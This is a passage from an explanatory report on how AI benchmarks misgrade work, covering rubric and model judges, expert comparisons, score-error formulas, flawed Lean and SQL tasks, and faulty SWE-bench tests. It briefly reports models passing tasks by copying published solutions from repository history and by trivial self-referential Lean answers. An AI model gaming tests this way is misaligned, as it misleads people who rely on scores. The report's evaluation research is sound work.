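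Each requirement has a weight that reflects how important the paper's author considers it compared with others at the same level. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights 3 and 1. An agent meets half of the first contribution's equally weighted criteria and all of the second's. Its score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4, or 62.5%. If the two contributions had equal weights, the score would be 75%.

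The agent never sees the rubric and has to infer from the paper what to reproduce. Papers leave out details, so Starace and colleagues wrote an addendum for the agent that includes clarifications from the paper's authors and marks some parts of the work as out of scope. If a detail is still missing, the agent can make a reasonable choice and fail a criterion that assumes a different choice. The judge model can also wrongly reject work. When a submission is too long to read in full, the judge reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant, so it may miss the file that meets the criterion.

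False acceptances are most likely where the judge only reads code, because code can look right and still not run. A cheaper version of PaperBench uses only the code-development criteria, and its scores correlate weakly with those of the full test (r = 0.48).

Starace and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its decisions with those of human experts. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Random guessing scored 0.49, GPT-4o mini 0.59, GPT-4o 0.73 and o3-mini 0.83. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores once the judges had a rubric or an official answer. The results probably differ because applying a rubric to an exam answer takes much less skill than finding out what a large body of code does.

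Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent ones, because the models tended to make the same errors.

Experts don't always agree on how to apply a rubric either. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several models decided which criteria each response met on 101 tasks. Agreement between the experts was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Scott's π, and the best model judges agreed with the experts at 0.60 to 0.61. A model can therefore agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other and still leave a good deal of doubt about the right score. The wording of the criteria is part of the problem. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that model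 judges grading Thai bar-exam essays agreed on the part of the rubric with definite answers but disagreed on the part that called for interpretation.

### GDPval and blind comparison by professionals

Some work is hard to reduce to criteria. A client presentation, for example, has to be clear and suit its audience as well as be accurate. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore asked professionals which of two or more finished pieces of work they preferred. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and journalism. The results come from a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, which OpenAI has published.

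People with at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the expert's finished product. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. A model screened each submission for omissions, and at least three people then reviewed it. One reviewer, from the same occupation, had to confirm that another professional could complete the task with the information provided. In the gold subset, the graders later rated 89% of the tasks well specified, 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified.

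In each comparison, a grader from the same occupation saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and gave reasons. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 results, beat or tied with the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all those that Patwardhan and colleagues tested.

The graders could sometimes guess the source of the work they were judging, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Appearance also affected their judgments. When Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect the layout, among other checks, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

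Preferring one piece of work to another doesn't show that it is good enough to use. If both are poor, the less poor one still wins, and reading that win as "fit for use" is a false acceptance. Good work can also lose to better work. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

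To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the expert's. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a win and a tie agree by 50%. Agreement between human graders averaged 70.8%, but a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Individual verdicts are therefore noisy, so GDPval collects many of them.

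An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. It agreed less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access or a good understanding of audio. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper approximation and still recommends human experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge matched individual experts' preferences between research reports 68% of the time, although the study had only ten pairs.

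GDPval's prompts are unusually complete, but at work people often have to find out what a request involves. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context with versions of the prompts that were on average 42% as long. These versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work, which was worse with the shorter prompts than with the full ones.

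Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 struggled to work out the context. This is plausible where the missing information was in the files. But where the shorter prompt had dropped a formatting requirement, GPT-5 could have made a reasonable choice that the graders disliked. Giving the same short prompts to human professionals would help distinguish the two explanations. If the professionals also did worse, part of the drop would come from missing information that nobody could have recovered.

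### What checking costs

The table compares typical costs. The reliability figures use different measures on different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Cost of checking | Measured reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, numerical or symbolic check | almost nothing | recall of 0.86–0.93 in mathematics, 0.35–0.58 in general science |
| Model judge with a reference answer | small compared with generating the response | 88–89% agreement with people in two studies |
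| Model judge with a rubric (PaperBench) | about $66 per submission | F1 of 0.83 against experts |
| Blind comparison by experts (GDPval) | 109 minutes or $86 for a first review | 71% agreement between experts |

Chandak and colleagues found that asking questions without options and paying a model to judge the answers can cost less than a multiple-choice test, because models write longer responses when they are given options. On PaperBench, a model judge costs $66 per submission, which is cheap compared with the tens of hours that human grading took, but that price excludes the weeks spent on each rubric.

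Expert comparison takes a lot of expert time for each new model. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three responses per task and three grades per response, or 1,980 comparisons for each model on the 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model would take one full-time expert about a year.

Testers can save money by using the cheap method first and the expensive one only on doubtful cases. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model rechecked mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. It accepted 59% of the correct answers among them, but 21% of all the answers it accepted were wrong. Sending doubtful cases to people is more reliable but saves less. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* cites a calculus exam on which people had to grade about 70% of the items before the results were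 as accurate as human grading.

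## When ambiguous wording raises a score and when it lowers it

When an instruction leaves out something the author wanted, some responses will follow a reading the author didn't intend. Even a careful and expensive grader still has to pass or fail those responses. The omission raises the score if the grader passes them and lowers it if the grader fails them.

### Four combinations of wording and check

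The person who wrote the question about the days from 3 March to 10 March had an exhibition in mind and wanted the answer 8. Adding "counting both the first and the last day" would have made the wording precise. The check can also be strict or lax. In the table, the strict check accepts only 8, and the lax check accepts 7 or 8.

| | Strict check | Lax check |
|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | 8 passes and 7 fails, so the score is accurate | 7 passes although the wording rules it out, so the score can be too high |
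| Loose wording | 7 fails although it is a reasonable reading, so the score can be too low | Both pass, and whether the score is too high depends on what it is supposed to measure |

Suppose a model never makes a mistake with dates but, when the question doesn't specify how to count, answers 7 half the time and 8 the other half. It scores 100% with precise wording, but with loose wording it scores 50% under the strict check and 100% under the lax one. The lax check's 100% is a fair measure of the model's skill with dates, but it overstates how often the exhibition's organiser would get the right number from the original question, which is half the time.

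In one task, WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, combined precise wording with a lax check. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes an agent that passed after giving a route's duration as "45 + 8 minutes", although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

Ambiguous wording can lower a score when the check requires something the question doesn't state. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found seven such questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark of text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries). A model could pass them only if its query removed quotation marks from the data.

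### How the two kinds of error combine

Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, meaning that they do what the task writer intended. The false-acceptance rate, a, is the share of incorrect attempts that the grader passes. The false-rejection rate, r, is the share of correct attempts that the grader fails.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, 200 of them give the author what they wanted, and a and r are both 10%. The check passes 180 of the 200 good attempts and 80 of the 800 others, so a model with a true success rate of 20% scores 26%. A model with 900 good attempts gets 810 passes from those and 10 from the other 100, so it scores 82% instead of 90%. In general, the score S is

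S = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

Subtracting p from both sides gives the error in the score:

S − p = (1 − p)a − pr.

The faults inflate the score when (1 − p)a is greater than pr, that is, when p is below a/(a + r). They therefore tend to raise a weak model's score, because the check has more bad work to accept by mistake, and lower a strong model's, because it has more good work to reject. In the example, they also shrink the gap between the two models from 70 points to 56.

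| True success rate | Score if a = 10%, r = 10% | Score if a = 30%, r = 10% | Score if a = 3%, r = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 42% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 44% |
| 90% | 82% | 84% | 77% |
| Score is too high if the true rate is below | 50% | 75% | 17% |

The rates of 30% and 10% come from an example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The rates of 3% and 15% are close to those of the model judge in *Beyond Case Law*. That judge lowered the scores of all but very weak models.

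If testers know a and r, they can calculate p from the score S. Lee and colleagues use the correction p = (S − a)/(1 − a − r), which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. For the model that scored 26%, this gives 0.16/0.8, or 20%. To estimate a and r, people first have to grade a sample of the same kind of responses.

The correction can go badly wrong if the grader's error rates differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a model to judge biology answers from two small models. The quantity 1 − a − r, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The correction divides by this quantity, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by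 about eleven. When Fiedler applied error rates measured on one model to both, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

Uncorrected scores can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose r is 10% for both, but the check accepts 10% of one model's bad attempts and 30% of the other's. A model with a true rate of 60% then scores 58%, and a model with a true rate of 55% scores 63%.

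The formula doesn't count every false rejection in r. A model that answers 7 to the original question about March has solved it correctly as worded, so marking that answer wrong is a false rejection. But the author wanted a different answer, so the 7 lowers p and leaves r unchanged. The model that answers 7 half the time has a p of 50%, and with the strict check a and r are both zero. The formula then shows no error because the grader always follows the author's wishes, but the model scores half of what it would if the question stated how to count.

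### How a score becomes too high

A score can rise because a task's author neither states a requirement nor checks it. In some tasks written in the proof-checking language Lean, the model must find the smallest number with some property, and the author wants an actual number, such as 12. A model that may define the answer itself can write "the smallest number with this property" and then prove that this equals itself. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) does not count such results as solutions. For its benchmark, the paper fixes the answer in advance or rewrites the task, and leaves out tasks where either change would remove the mathematical question.

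Ambiguous wording also inflates a score when the grader accepts an easier reading. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic check picked out the promising answers, and that mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had meant.

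A grader that accepted any valid argument would have passed 31.5% of the 200 answers instead of 6.5%. It would have accepted 50 of the 187 answers that missed the intended problem, so a in the formula would be 27%. The automatic check had already discarded most of the 700 answers, so these percentages are not success rates on the whole collection.

Some of these problems were too easy because Erdős or the website had left something out. More often, the cause was a term with two accepted meanings. The website explained which meaning it used, but Feng and colleagues hadn't given the agent those conventions. Many of the resulting solutions were trivial.

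Sometimes the grader decides what the task means only after seeing the response. The First Proof referees had to do this for the problem that didn't specify how wide a range of probabilities to cover. A grader who gives the benefit of the doubt may pass two responses that interpret the same task differently. Anthropic similarly warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent judgments.

Judges of translations from English into Lean constantly have to decide whether a small difference in meaning matters. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) studied a translation system whose output a model judge had rated 97% correct, but Lean experts accepted only 66%. The judge had often dismissed small differences that changed the problem.

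The size of that gap is uncertain. The system could make up to 128 attempts at each translation, and the experts looked only at the first one that was valid Lean code. If the judge could choose from all 128, it had many more chances to find one it would accept. With a single attempt per problem, the same judge was slightly stricter than the experts. It accepted about 50% of the translations of the test problems, while the experts accepted 55%.

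Repeated attempts can also raise a score by letting the model try different readings. Suppose a question has four equally likely readings, the grader accepts only one, and the model always solves the reading it picks. It passes 25% of the time on one attempt. If it picks afresh each time, the chance that at least one of four attempts passes (pass@4) is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Its mean@4 is still 25%, and so is the chance that somebody who asks once gets the intended result. The extra attempts help only because the grader can pick out any attempt that matches the author's intended reading. If the model uses the same reading in all four attempts at a question, pass@4 averages 25% across many such questions.

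When a model gets several attempts at a task, a lax check gives it more chances to pass with a bad one. If the check accepts one bad attempt in ten at random, a model that can't do the task at all has a 34% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (pass@4). The increase is usually smaller in practice because errors aren't random, and a weak test tends to accept the same mistake every time. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual grading and found that the gap between them persisted as the number of attempts grew. False acceptances were also more common on harder benchmarks.

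Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, took programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them through a more thorough set. Passing programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even if they could keep trying until a program passed the ordinary tests.

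Weaker models will have a larger share of false passes even if the check's error rates are the same for every model. With a and r both at 10%, 80 of the 260 passes by the model with a 20% success rate are false acceptances, or 31%, compared with 10 of 820, or 1%, for the model with a 90% success rate.

### How a score becomes too low

A benchmark lowers scores most directly by enforcing a requirement that the instruction never mentions, as Spider 2.0-Snow did with quotation marks. A missing condition can also make a task impossible. In miniF2F, a set of 488 school and competition mathematics problems in English and Lean, Ospanov and colleagues found 16 Lean statements that were unprovable because of errors such as missing brackets and the wrong function from Lean's library.

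The same kind of omission can raise a score if the check also accepts disproofs. One Lean version of a famous open problem about four-dimensional shapes left out the Hausdorff condition, which excludes certain badly behaved spaces. According to *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving*, somebody has since added the condition and written a counterexample to the old statement. No model could have proved the old statement, but one that was allowed to disprove it could have passed without making progress on the open problem.

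A model can also fail a task by finding a solution the author didn't expect. Anthropic describes a customer-service task in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The loophole gave the simulated customer a better result than the expected solution, but the model failed the task. That was a false rejection only if the author wanted the best result for the customer rather than the result the airline had in mind, and an airline might well object to the loophole.

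On several agent benchmarks, false rejections seem to outweigh false acceptances. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clearer instructions made agents succeed more consistently over repeated runs. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to flag faulty tasks. Removing those tasks raised average scores on two benchmarks by 9.9% and 9.6%. This is weaker evidence than repairing the tasks would provide, because removing tasks that are merely hard also raises the average.

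### A true pass on an easier task

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a statement listed as Erdős problem 124, writing the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it, and the proof passed. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed in Lean community Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that it correctly proved something Erdős had asked. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had proved the easier one. As far as Bloom could tell, the proof had no bearing on the harder version, which came from the original paper.

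If the task was to prove the easier version, the proof was a true pass. The only mistake would be to report it as a solution to the harder problem. Changing the statement or describing the result accurately would prevent that, but a better checker wouldn't. If the task's author wanted the harder version and wrote the easier one by accident, the same proof would be a false acceptance, because it wouldn't prove what the author intended. A proof checker can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to find out what the author wanted.

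This problem affects any collection of formal statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. Automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and when people inspect the successes, they mostly find that the formal statement was wrong.

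At least 83% of the 291 errors arose when somebody translated a sound problem into Lean. Others came from the original wording. The question in Erdős problem 978 was whether a certain expression is "power-free" (not divisible by a certain kind of power) infinitely often. After several attempts to write this in Lean, the English version gained conditions, including that a number k is greater than 3 and not a power of two. A mathematician might have assumed some of these conditions, but they must be stated explicitly for a proof checker.

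Not every success is an error of this kind. People had written and reviewed a Lean statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, before anyone announced a counterexample. A Lean proof using that statement then confirmed the counterexample.

### When tighter wording lowered a score

If ambiguous wording inflates scores, clarifying it should sometimes lower them. Few published tests show this directly. One reason may be that auditors often review only the tasks that models failed, where a correction can rarely lower the score.

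The clearest case is the revision of miniF2F, in which Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 Lean statements to match the English problems. Some of the originals had left out part of the problem or added a helpful assumption. Others covered only non-negative numbers when the English problem covered all real numbers. In a second, harder version, the team also restored the original competition wording, so the model often had to find the answer as well as prove it.

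The table shows the results of five automated provers on the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F. Each prover had 32 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Original statements | Corrected statements | Competition wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
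| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every score fell after the corrections, although some of the corrections helped the models. Thirteen of the test problems had been impossible to prove, and Goedel-V2 solved eight of them after the repair. Another 85 had been too easy. On the 45 that the team considered excessively simplified, Goedel-V2 fell from 42 solved to 36, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL from 21 to 10.

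These groups account for most of the net loss for four of the provers, but for only about two of the 19 problems Goedel-V2 lost. Most of Goedel-V2's drop must therefore come from other changes to the statements or from chance.

A computer checked the proofs before and after the revision, so a change in how strictly they were judged can't explain the fall. However, the original Lean statements specified easier problems precisely, so they weren't ambiguous, and the provers solved the problems they were given. The inflation came from treating those proofs as solutions to the competition problems. The provers in the table are also old now. *Formal Conjectures* notes that newer systems solve more than 99% of the original miniF2F, and it's unclear how much lower they would score on the corrected version.

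Ospanov and colleagues also measured the effect of a stricter grading rule. They had one system translate the original English problems into Lean and a prover solve the translations. The best pair of translator and prover scored 77.5% on the test problems when every valid proof earned credit, but 49.2% when proofs of excessively simplified problems earned nothing. On the corrected benchmark, where the English and Lean statements matched, the same pair scored 74.2% under the first rule and 69.7% under the stricter one, so the choice of rule mattered much less.

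The results for text-to-SQL are more mixed. Jin and Zhu checked 100 random tasks from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and found that 48 needed correcting. They changed the question in 19 tasks and the reference query in 41. In six, they changed the database so that wrong queries would no longer produce the right result by luck.

One of the questions was which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. It didn't specify the year, or whether to give the driver's name or identification number. The database stored lap times as text, so the reference query could rank a two-minute lap as slower than an eleven-minute one. Jin and Zhu rewrote the question to cover every year and require the identification number, fixed the query, and added a lap of just over eleven minutes so that queries with the sorting error would fail.

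They then tested 16 agents on the old and new versions. Twelve scored higher and four scored lower. On average, 16.4 answers per agent changed from fail to pass and 8.0 changed from pass to fail, so the faults had mostly lowered scores but had also produced many undeserved passes. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. Two of the passes that SFT CodeS-15B lost were on questions where it had made the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference query.

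The agents' ranking also changed, with the first-place agent dropping to seventh and CHESS rising from seventh to a tie for first. The rank correlation between the old and new results, which would be 1 if the order had stayed the same, was only 0.32. Because Jin and Zhu corrected questions, reference queries and data together, their results don't show how much of the change came from the wording.

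## Hidden requirements and loose checks in software and computer-use tasks

Software benchmarks are especially prone to mismatches between the instruction and the check because different people often wrote the two at different times and for different purposes. The best-known example is SWE-bench, released in 2023, whose tasks come from the records of public programming projects.

### From a bug report to a task

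A repository holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. On GitHub, a website that hosts many public repositories, people report a bug or ask for a new feature by opening an issue. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes tests to show that it works. The project's maintainers discuss the change and merge it into the program once they are satisfied.

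SWE-bench turns a finished exchange of this kind into a task. The model receives the text of an issue from one of 12 Python projects, along with a copy of the repository from before the fix. It has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if the tests that failed on the old code now succeed and no others break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model doesn't see these tests.

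The developers' fix serves as the reference solution, and the tests check that particular patch, whose author had already chosen names, error messages and the order of operations. The person who opened the issue usually knew none of these choices. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that issues and pull requests often involve long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the merged code and the tests don't always match.

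In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst mismatches from SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, looking for vague issue descriptions, overly specific tests and test environments that caused unrelated failures. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon quoted scores on it when they released strong models.

### Tests that require more than the issue

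In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. The counts in the table were calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

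| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce an implementation detail that the issue doesn't require ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the issue doesn't describe ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The person who opened the issue complains that this tool ignores type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable should hold, and wants the diagram to show something like "a : String".

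The developers' fix added a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import it by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A model that puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, or in an existing function, may produce correct diagrams, but the test file will stop with an import error before checking any of them. Naming the function in the instruction, or testing the finished diagrams instead, would prevent this false rejection.

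Another task with wide tests concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, the function doesn't return 0, even though 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0.

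A model can fix this with a small change. However, the developers' pull request resolved three issues and, according to its notes, also added support for composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime). The benchmark kept the tests for all three issues but gave the model the text of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

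The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The 362 tasks OpenAI didn't review may contain more faults.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used AI judges to look for unstated requirements in the tests of all 500 tasks. They first tried the judges on 206 tasks whose status was known from human audits and agents' results. The judges flagged 89% of the tasks that human auditors had called overspecified and 4% of those known to be fine. On the full benchmark, the judges flagged 23% of tasks. On average, thirty leading submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

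That difference alone doesn't prove the tests were unfair, since complicated tasks may be both harder and more likely to have hidden requirements. But when Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests, 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed on the flagged tasks passed. This would raise the average score on the whole benchmark by about nine points. Some of that gain may be undeserved, because a relaxed test can also accept an incorrect patch.

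### How knowing the published fix helps

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench's projects are all public, and many companies train models on public code. A model that has seen pylint's published fix can simply use the name `get_annotation`.

OpenAI noticed the effect when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, equal to about six points on the benchmark. The tests for one task from Django, a framework for building websites, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's developers had added it in version 4.1.

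Such a patch may do exactly what the developers wanted, so the pass isn't necessarily a false acceptance. But it is poor evidence of programming skill, because an equally skilled model that didn't remember the fix would fail. Suppose a model can solve 75% of well-specified tasks and none of those with a hidden requirement. Remembering the fix raises its chance of success by 25 percentage points on a well-specified task and by 100 points on one with a hidden requirement, a gain four times as large. For a model that already solves 90% of well-specified tasks, the gain is ten times as large, so contamination and vague wording do more damage together as models improve.

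To see how common such memories were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but it did not measure how many of their passes depended on it.

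OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which introduces a repaired version, explains that people wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements and an interface description for each original task. These additions could have supplied a name like `get_annotation`.

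Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates OpenAI's audit of the public tasks to July 2026. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks in parallel. In one review, AI agents ran the code and inspected the repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the results as about 30% broken and withdrew its five-month-old recommendation.

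Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project. The instruction called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would fail.

OpenAI also renamed "narrow tests" to "overly strict tests" and "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts". The second change places the fault in the instruction instead of the tests, and either description is fair. The `nthroot_mod` task could be fixed equally well by deleting the tests for the other two issues or by adding those issues to the instruction.

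Before the audit, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored about 70%, so at least roughly ten points of the 80.3% must have come from tasks that the auditors considered broken.

| Who judged the tasks | Broken | Sound | Fewest points from broken tasks |
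|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | 7.7 |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | 30% | 70% | 10.3 |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | 14.4 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of the sound tasks and 30% of the benchmark was broken, 17 points of its score came from broken tasks, so it passed more than half of them.

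Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, explain part of this. The agents and researcher judged that 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks had low-coverage tests, while for 9.4% of tasks this was the label the engineers chose most often. Those tasks would account for at most 4.1 of the 7.7 points in the first row or 9.4 of the 14.4 in the last, and only if the best model passed all of them. However, the engineers often gave a task several labels, so some tasks with a different main fault may also have had weak tests.

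A model can also guess a hidden requirement, especially when nearby code follows a consistent naming pattern. Strict tests reject many correct solutions but accept those that happen to match the reference. Some of the 200 or 249 tasks may not have been broken, although "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task.

Finally, the model may have known the published fix or found it during the test. In a footnote to its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, quoted by Ganhotra, OpenAI said that labs had seen evidence of memorisation on this benchmark. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models had copied solutions from the repository's history. A model that copies the reference solution can pass a task that is nearly impossible to solve from the instruction alone.

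OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't work out how much each explanation contributes. The repaired version now has 642 tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a newer benchmark, with change requests that practising engineers wrote specifically for testing.

### Tests that check too little

OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal strict tests than lax ones. By contrast, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended that benchmark, reported on a random sample of 100 tasks. The audit, carried out with help from Claude, found that lenient tests were a leading fault.

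One of the tasks comes from NodeBB, a program for running online forums. People should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests for this include an email address, so a patch that still required one would pass. The post also describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose tests contain a bug. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator "is not one of" should return true. The test requires false because of a mistake the developers only corrected later, so a correct patch fails and one that repeats the mistake passes.

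The post's other main complaint is that the requirement lists often include details of the reference solution that no test checks. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies how such hints from a reference solution change what an agent knows. Filling a gap in an instruction by copying from the solution can give part of the solution away.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of weak tests on SWE-bench Verified. They used AI models to write extra tests for code that the original tests had missed. They also had models produce plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or nearly 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

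A Django task shows both a benefit and a drawback of a stronger test. The issue asks developers to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without converting it. Those patches fail the added test, which uses a password that isn't text, such as a number.

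Yu and colleagues treat all 25 as wrong. A developer could object that the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. If handling them is part of using the new method correctly, the old test was too lax, but if it is an extra feature, the new test adds a hidden requirement. To limit this risk, Yu and colleagues had a model look for tests too closely tied to the reference solution and make them more general. The reference solution still had to pass every final test, so the tests could still require behaviour that its developers had chosen arbitrarily.

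Aggarwal and Hu found that relaxing strict tests raised the average score by about nine points, while Yu and colleagues found that strengthening weak tests lowered it by 14.6 points. If both sets of corrections are right, the original average was only about six points too high, but almost a quarter of the individual verdicts were wrong. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have studied different submissions, and both relied on AI models.

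Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge patches. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had an AI judge decide which patches solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

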